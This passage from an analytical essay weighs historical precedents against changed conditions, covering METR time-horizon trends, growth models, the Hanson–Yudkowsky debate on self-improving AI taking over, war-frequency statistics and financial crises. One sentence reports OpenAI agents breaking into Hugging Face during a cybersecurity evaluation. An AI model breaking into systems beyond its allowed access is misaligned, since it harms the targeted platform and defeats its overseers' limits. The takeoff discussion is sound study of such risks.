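Thompson is far more worried about AI's dangers than about its effect on jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the two need different arguments. They write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their case against extreme measures to prevent misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can prepare.

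A forecaster in 1938 could have learned nothing about the danger of nuclear fission from how slowly factories reorganised around electricity. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States used it to destroy two cities in August 1945, before anyone had built a nuclear power station.

Harm can also begin during testing, without any customer changing how they work. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lambert found that the incident was one of the few things about AI that ordinary people brought up.

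Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that an invention can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier ones. That is a fair objection to treating gradual effects as proof that AI is like earlier technologies, but it isn't evidence that AI is different. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If it will, the usual reassurance that displaced workers find other work loses its basis, because it depended on machines leaving some tasks to people.

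In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This condition makes the argument more defensible but narrower, because we can't tell from the history of electricity whether such a discontinuity will happen.

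### How fast is AI improving?

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from the evaluation organisation METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to find out how long each takes. Researchers then fit a curve to an AI system's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, the chance that the AI succeeds is roughly

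P = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and says nothing about how long the AI works on them.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth had been slower before, with a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of models that reason step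 by step before answering.

The speed of the trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

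METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in that a computer can usually check the answers. When METR tried tasks that need more judgement, the results were worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a similar test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

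Ordinary work at AI companies falls in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but it implies a horizon of a few hours, not 27. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam inferred those estimates from a separate index of AI ability, so the 33 is rough, but a large gap is plausible.

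Narayanan and Kapoor can point to this gap as a reason for slow adoption. Their critics can reply that the success rate on OpenAI's real tasks doubled in seven months, much faster than anything in the history of factory motors. Both are right, and a forecast for the next five years depends on whether judgement improves as quickly as programming did.

### Hanson's growth modes

Factory electrification is a precedent from within one period of fairly steady economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson looked at a far longer record in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), fitting curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the simplest version, output is a sum of terms that each double at a fixed rate:

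Y(*t*) = *k*₁2^(*t*/*d*₁) + *k*₂2^(*t*/*d*₂) + *k*₃2^(*t*/*d*₃).

Each *d* is the doubling time of one way of making a living, and each *k* is its size at the start. Hanson preferred a more complicated version that lets one mode either replace or support another, which gave these doubling times:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
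| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested such a change within a century.

Economic statistics might provide little warning. Suppose a new industry makes up a millionth of the world economy and doubles every two weeks. After 20 weeks it is only about a thousandth of the economy, but after 40 weeks it is as large as everything else combined.

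The figure for industry is the weakest part of the forecast. In Hanson's model, the economy is still approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, but world output has grown by only about 3% a year since 2000, which doubles it about every 23 years. If industry's true doubling time is 20 years, the industrial economy grows only 45 times faster than the farming economy did. The next doubling time would then be anywhere from four weeks to more than five months, depending on which earlier transition the next one resembles. The forecast is also based on only two transitions, and the figures for the older one depend on guesses about how many people lived in the Stone Age.

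### A curve that reaches infinity

David Roodman fitted a smooth curve to the last 12,000 years instead of a series of steps. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts from the idea that a larger economy supports more people and more research, which make it grow faster. Without the random variation that Roodman adds, the core of the model is

dY/d*t* = *s*Y^(1+B).

Here Y is world output and *s* sets the overall speed. If B is zero, output grows at a constant percentage rate. If B is above zero, the percentage rate rises as the economy grows, and the solution is

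Y(*t*) = [*s*B(T − *t*)]^(−1/B),

which becomes infinite at a finite date, T. Roodman's estimate of B was roughly 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling took 20 years, the following ones would take 13.7, then 9.3, then 6.4, and so on. All the infinitely many doublings would be over in about 63 years. With random variation and the historical data included, Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047.

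Output can't be infinite, so the model must eventually fail. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and notes that the economy might collapse instead of exploding if it used up its natural resources. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicted.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population in the journal *Science*. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026 and implied about 27 billion people by 2020, when the actual population was 7.8 billion. The curve failed because more output stopped leading to faster population growth in the 1960s, as people in richer countries were having fewer children.

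People who expect sudden acceleration and people who say that such curves always bend can therefore cite the same record. The rise of farming and industry shows that growth can become many times faster, and the population curve shows that acceleration can stop. But world population rose almost a thousandfold between the start of farming and the 1960s, and for most of that time anyone who predicted an imminent bend would have been wrong. METR's trend must bend too, because a doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, which would turn 27 hours into more than 1,300 working years by late 2031. We can't infer from this whether it will bend before or after AI can do most human work.

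It would help to know whether the broken feedback could start again. If AI can do research, a richer economy can pay for more researchers by building more computers, without waiting for children to grow up. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) considers both a large acceleration of this kind and a future in which AI only continues the growth that electricity and computers brought.

### How rare are sudden jumps?

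World output combines thousands of technologies, so it may hide jumps in individual ones. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for these jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

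They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which cut message times from days to minutes or hours. Others were the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, and a material discovered in 1987 that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials did.

The researchers found ten jumps in 37 trends, but they chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so the rate would be lower for trends chosen at random. Most of the trends also cover a long time. If they averaged 100 years each, the rate would be ten jumps in 3,700 years, or about one chance in 370 per trend each year. Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic, so the jumps aren't all independent.

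A technology can jump ahead on one measure without jumping ahead on the one that matters. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar. Large jumps are rare, so anyone who predicts one in AI needs a specific reason, but they happen often enough that nobody should rule one out.

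### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* what such a reason would look like. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours, and that a single project could end up more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but across an economy in which many groups traded and copied each other's improvements.

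Hanson relied on the farming and industrial revolutions. Both sped up growth enormously, but no single village or company took over the world, because innovations spread and most were useful only when combined with others. Yudkowsky relied on the evolution of human intelligence. Our brains are only three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's and evolved by the same slow process, yet they let us build cities and reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also used the example of the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Physicists added uranium layer by layer with little effect, until each fission set off slightly more than one other. The reaction then doubled every two minutes.

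Hanson and Yudkowsky chose different precedents because they disagreed about what makes a precedent good. Hanson wanted ideas that had already worked in many familiar cases, and thought Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement had not been tested that way. Yudkowsky thought a shared mechanism mattered more than a long record, and that farming and industry lacked the essential one, since neither had made the human brain any better at inventing things. This is what Bartha calls a critical difference. But the evolution of the brain is an imperfect precedent too, because evolution had no rivals that could copy its discoveries.

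We can now check some of their claims. Several large companies compete closely to build the best AI, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson stressed how much knowledge an intelligent system would need, and today's models learn from enormous amounts of text. But he had praised Cyc, a project in which people entered knowledge by hand, and general learning methods have worked better. One model can now write programs, prove theorems and hold a conversation, which is closer to the general intelligence Yudkowsky described than to a collection of specialised tools. Hanson also expected computer copies of human brains to come before AI of human ability, which now looks very unlikely.

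Their main disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for early signs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

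A doubling of speed over about a year is much slower than the takeoff Yudkowsky described, but we might see it early on under either account. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the estimate rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents AI labour from speeding up research. The estimate doesn't rule out such a shortage later. If progress kept accelerating while the supply of computing power stayed fixed, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's mechanism, but we can't learn from farming or industry whether this will happen.

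## How should a precedent be weighed against reasons to think conditions have changed?

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle their debate with history because they disagreed about whether the future would work as the past had. Many arguments over precedents stall for the same reason. One person cites a long record, another replies that conditions have changed, and the first cites the record again. Repeating the record cannot help, and this can be proved in a few lines.

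### Why old data cannot reveal a recent change

Consider two hypotheses about the process that produces some kind of disaster. According to U, the process has not changed. According to C, it was exactly as U describes until some recent date and has been different since. Let E stand for everything people observed before that date. U and C describe the same process over that period, so E is equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule,

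P(C | E) / P(U | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | U)] × [P(C) / P(U)] = P(C) / P(U).

The first bracket equals one, so the old record doesn't affect the odds of a change. If we thought they were one to nine before looking at the record, we should still think so afterwards, whether it covers a century or a million years.

If nothing has changed, we can estimate the rate from the old record. The record may also contain earlier changes that we can count. If a volcano has switched between quiet and active phases three times in 30,000 years, the chance that it switched during the past century is about 1%. But that figure assumes that whatever causes the switches has stayed the same, and the proof applies to that assumption too.

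Observations from after the change can distinguish U from C, but only slowly when disasters are rare. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000 a year and the new rate under C is 1 in 100, it would take about 256 years without a disaster to favour U by ten to one. Knowledge of the mechanism can work much faster. For example, people could know that the possible consequences of war had changed in 1945 without counting nuclear wars.

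The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar problem in ordinary predictions, which he called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his invented word "grue", which describes anything that is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after that date.

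Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition includes a date. He defined "bleen" the other way round, as blue before the date and green after it, and someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green". He proposed that we prefer words with a longer history of successful use in predictions, which he called better entrenched. This is a reasonable account of why we expect continuity by default, but we can't use it to decide when to stop expecting it. A hazard that was low until 1945 and high afterwards sounds as contrived as grue until we add that people built nuclear weapons that year, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to expect emeralds to change.

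### Adding the risk that the record no longer applies

Since an old record cannot show that it still applies, a forecast has to allow for the possibility that it doesn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing this. They were writing about scientific arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

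P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

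We can use the same formula for a precedent by letting A mean that the old rate still applies. Take 1 in 87,000 a year, the ceiling that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from human survival. Suppose we are 90% confident that it still applies, and think the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year if it does not. Then

P(X) = 0.9 × 1/87,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,100. The 10% doubt supplies about nine-tenths of the total.

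| Chance that the old rate no longer applies | Yearly risk in that case | Total yearly risk | Share of the total due to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 91% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 49,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 990 | 99% |

A better estimate of the old rate would hardly change the total in the main example. If the rate were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 87,000, the total would fall only from 1 in 9,100 to 1 in 9,900. Researchers would learn more by studying the new conditions.

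The last two rows of the table use the same level of confidence in the old record, yet one total is about fifty times the other. Anyone can get almost any answer from this formula by picking a suitable figure for the risk under changed conditions, so that figure needs its own evidence. The fact that things might be different now is a reason for some doubt about the old rate, but not a reason to put the risk under changed conditions at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

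Conditions may also have changed for the better. Suppose we split the 10% doubt evenly between a new rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in a million. The total risk is then about 1 in 17,000. The possible improvement barely lowers it because the old rate was already very low. Ord and colleagues make the same point about scientific arguments. If an argument that gives an extremely low estimate is flawed, the true risk could be far above the estimate but only slightly below it.

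### How much doubt is reasonable?

There is some evidence about how often scientific arguments go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right. Even an expert like Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age far too low, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.

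Dar and colleagues' argument from cosmic rays, which put the risk from strangelets at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the LHC. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to justify using such a number as the total risk.

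But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real. In the strangelet example, if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below about 1 in 1.5 million, the 0.3% doubt would add less than 1 in 500 million to the risk. Ord and colleagues think it would be overly bold to assume a very low chance without a substantial argument. That seems right for a machine that could destroy the Earth, but assuming a high chance also requires an argument. Otherwise the formula could make almost any activity look dangerous.

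Ord and colleagues consider this objection using the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is harmless. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so failing to drop it is just as likely to cause a disaster. The second figure therefore has to come from some account, even a rough one, of how the disaster would happen. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that engineers worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested expert judgements. Such judgements are acceptable for the second figure if the experts explain what they are based on.

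Independent evidence can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments that the old rate still applies each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. In the table, that lowers the total from 1 in 9,100 to 1 in 47,000. Giddings and Mangano's safety case for the LHC has this structure, since the argument about dense stars matters only if black holes fail to evaporate. The chances of failure can't simply be multiplied when the arguments share data or a model.

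### Has war become less dangerous since 1945?

Detecting a change from statistics alone, without a theory of its cause, can take a long time. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with data on 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large wars. From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, only five began, or one every 12.8 years.

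To judge how surprising this is, Clauset simulated histories in which the danger never changed. Each simulation kept the wars' real starting dates but drew their sizes at random from the 95 recorded sizes. 62% of the simulations contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A peace like the recent one is therefore quite likely to occur at some point in two centuries, even if the danger stays constant.

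Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the slower pattern would have to last about 100 more years before 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said a model that included who fights, where and why might shorten the wait.

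The 62% figure applies to any long stretch in the record. Someone who already suspected a change around 1945, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, would consider only the years since. If large wars began at random at the average rate for the whole record, the chance of five or fewer in those 64 years would be about 15%. That is still unremarkable, but the peace is somewhat stronger evidence of a change if there was already reason to suspect one at that date.

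Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, explain how a long record can hide a recent change. For example, 500 tosses of a fair coin might be followed by 65 tosses of one that lands heads only 30% of the time. Testing all 565 tosses together would hide the change, because we would expect about 270 heads, which is well within the normal range for a fair coin. But we would expect only 19 or 20 heads in the last 65 tosses, and a fair coin would produce so few only about once in a thousand tries.

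They also found that the answer about war depends on what we count and where we divide the record. When they measured deaths per head of world population, included civil wars, and moved the dividing date to 1950, they could reject the hypothesis of no change. Each choice is open to dispute. Clauset objects that dividing by population nearly always makes violence seem to decline, because the population has grown so much. Moving the date also puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, two of the deadliest wars on their list, in the earlier period.

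Other researchers have used the data to estimate the date of any change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) analysed the sizes of all 95 wars and found that the most likely year for a change was 1950. An analysis on a University of Oslo blog, which used only the 51 deadliest wars, found 1965 instead. The difference in size before and after 1965 had a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a gap so large would be rare if nothing had changed. But 1965 was chosen because the contrast was clearest there, so the p-value overstates the evidence. A more general test that assumed no particular date did not reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed.

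Outside knowledge can help date a change if it is independent of the data. In *Pi-Change*, Jacobs and Chen (2026) set their algorithm to favour changes near the starts of the two world wars, and it found changes in 1913 and 1946. But those wars are the largest events in the data, so using them to pick the dates partly uses the same evidence twice. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence, the frequency of certain words in books, but relies on the strong assumption that word frequencies and wars changed at the same time.

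The danger may still have changed since 1945. Clauset accepts substantial evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely, and concludes only that any change in the overall pattern cannot have been dramatic. The case for a safer world depends mostly on those mechanisms and whether they will last. Counting years of peace is a poor substitute for examining them. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a nineteenth-century writer who took nearly forty years of peace as a sign that wars were becoming rarer, but both world wars followed.

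### When people wrongly say that this time is different

In finance, people have more often dismissed an old record too soon than trusted it for too long. In the ironically titled *This Time Is Different*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) examined financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries. While working together at the International Monetary Fund, the two economists had kept hearing why a crisis could not happen. Argentina was supposedly safe because it had fixed its currency to the dollar, Brazil because it had let its currency float, and Turkey because it was in Europe. All three countries got into serious trouble.

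Argentina and Brazil had credited their safety to opposite policies. Neither explanation addressed the mechanism that Reinhart and Rogoff found behind many crises, in which borrowers build up short-term debt that they must keep renewing, and lenders suddenly lose confidence. In late 2007, Reinhart and Rogoff compared the United States with earlier cases and found the same boom in house prices and credit, and the same heavy borrowing from abroad. They warned that share and house prices would fall sharply if the pattern held, as it did in 2008.

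Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in a paper also called *This Time is Different*, note that major defaults usually come years or decades apart, which creates the illusion that conditions have changed. Rogoff said in a 2018 lecture that "one cannot study 100 year floods with 25 years of data." France defaulted about every 30 years for a couple of centuries. If its defaults had come at random at that rate, a lender would have had a 43% chance of seeing none for 25 years.

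These cases don't show what share of novelty claims are false, because Reinhart and Rogoff started from crises. If officials said that conditions had changed and were right, no crisis followed and the claim was forgotten. Conditions can also change for one outcome and not another. Reinhart and Rogoff found that countries eventually stop defaulting repeatedly on their debts, as France did, but that rich countries remain about as prone to banking crises as poorer ones. Someone who said in 1900 that France had changed would have been right about government default and wrong about banks. Anyone claiming that conditions have changed therefore has to specify which outcome they mean.

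### What keeps a list of differences from excusing any forecast?

Every new case differs from old ones in many ways, so anyone who dislikes a precedent can usually list ten differences. If each halved the risk, together they would cut it about a thousandfold. But multiplying the reductions is valid only if the differences affect the risk independently, and they seldom do. For example, better hospitals, faster diagnosis and more doctors may all result from a country growing richer.

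A useful first check is whether the difference changes a step that the harm depends on. The slow debris from a collider was a relevant difference, because a strangelet has to stop before it can grow. Turkey's location in Europe was not relevant, because it does not stop lenders from demanding their money back. A second check is whether the same difference was present in earlier cases. Someone who cites a country's floating currency as protection, for example, should check whether other floating currencies have collapsed.

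It also helps to work out how large the differences would have to be. For example, the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease would have to have increased 14-fold to reach 1 in 1,000. The list of differences should also include those that push the other way. George Ball and McGeorge Bundy each listed differences only for the Vietnam precedent they wanted to reject, and a single list covering both precedents would have been more informative.

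### A procedure and an invented lake

These checks fit into a procedure that a forecaster can carry out on one page:

1. Name the quantity to transfer, with its units.
2. Describe the mechanism that produced it in the old cases.
3. State the range of conditions that the record covers.
4. List the differences, where each acts in the mechanism, and whether it raises or lowers the quantity.
5. Write down an observation that would show the precedent failing.

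Suppose a mountain lake lies behind a natural dam of loose rock, above a town that no flood has ever reached. Some residents feel safe because the dam has stood for 6,000 years. Others say the climate has changed so much that the past is irrelevant.

The past record should be used to estimate the chance per year that the lake bursts through its dam. Layers of mud in the valley show that this has happened 12 times in 6,000 years, with new rockfalls rebuilding the dam each time, so the chance is 1 in 500 a year. Those floods were too small to reach the town, but the lake is now much larger.

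In each case, ice or rock fell into the lake, and the wave washed over the dam and cut through it. Mud on the lake bed records 120 falls of ice or rock, so there was one every 50 years, and one in ten broke the dam. The residents can therefore check the frequency of falls separately from the chance that a fall breaks the dam, as in Steel's step-by-step comparisons.

The record covers both cold and warm centuries, but the lake was never more than 40 metres deep in that time. It is now 60 metres deep, so reweighting the old cases cannot show what happens at that depth.

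Warmer weather has thawed the slopes above the lake, which should make falls more common. There have been four in the 36 years since the thaw began, but we would expect fewer than one at the old rate. The chance of four or more at that rate is under 1%, so the residents should use the new rate of about one every nine years. The lake's greater depth affects what happens after a fall and probably makes each one more dangerous. The town has also grown, but that raises the number of people in danger, not the chance of a flood, so it should be calculated separately.

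If one fall in ten still breaks the dam, the yearly risk is now 1 in 90. Suppose engineers are 70% confident that one in ten still holds, and think that otherwise one fall in three would break the dam, based on floods from deeper lakes elsewhere. The chance that a fall breaks the dam is then 0.7 × 1/10 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 17%, and the yearly risk is about 1 in 53, more than nine times the old rate. Lowering the lake to 40 metres by digging a channel would bring it back within the range of the record and remove most of the engineers' doubt, but the yearly risk would still be about 1 in 90 because falls are now more frequent.

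Both new figures could be wrong. Twenty years without a fall would be about six times as probable at the old rate of falls as at the new one, so it would be a good reason to lower the estimate. The one-in-ten figure would be wrong if a small fall, of a size that never sent water over the dam in the old record, did so now. The engineers should write down that size before the next fall, because afterwards it would be easy to find a reason to call that fall an exception.
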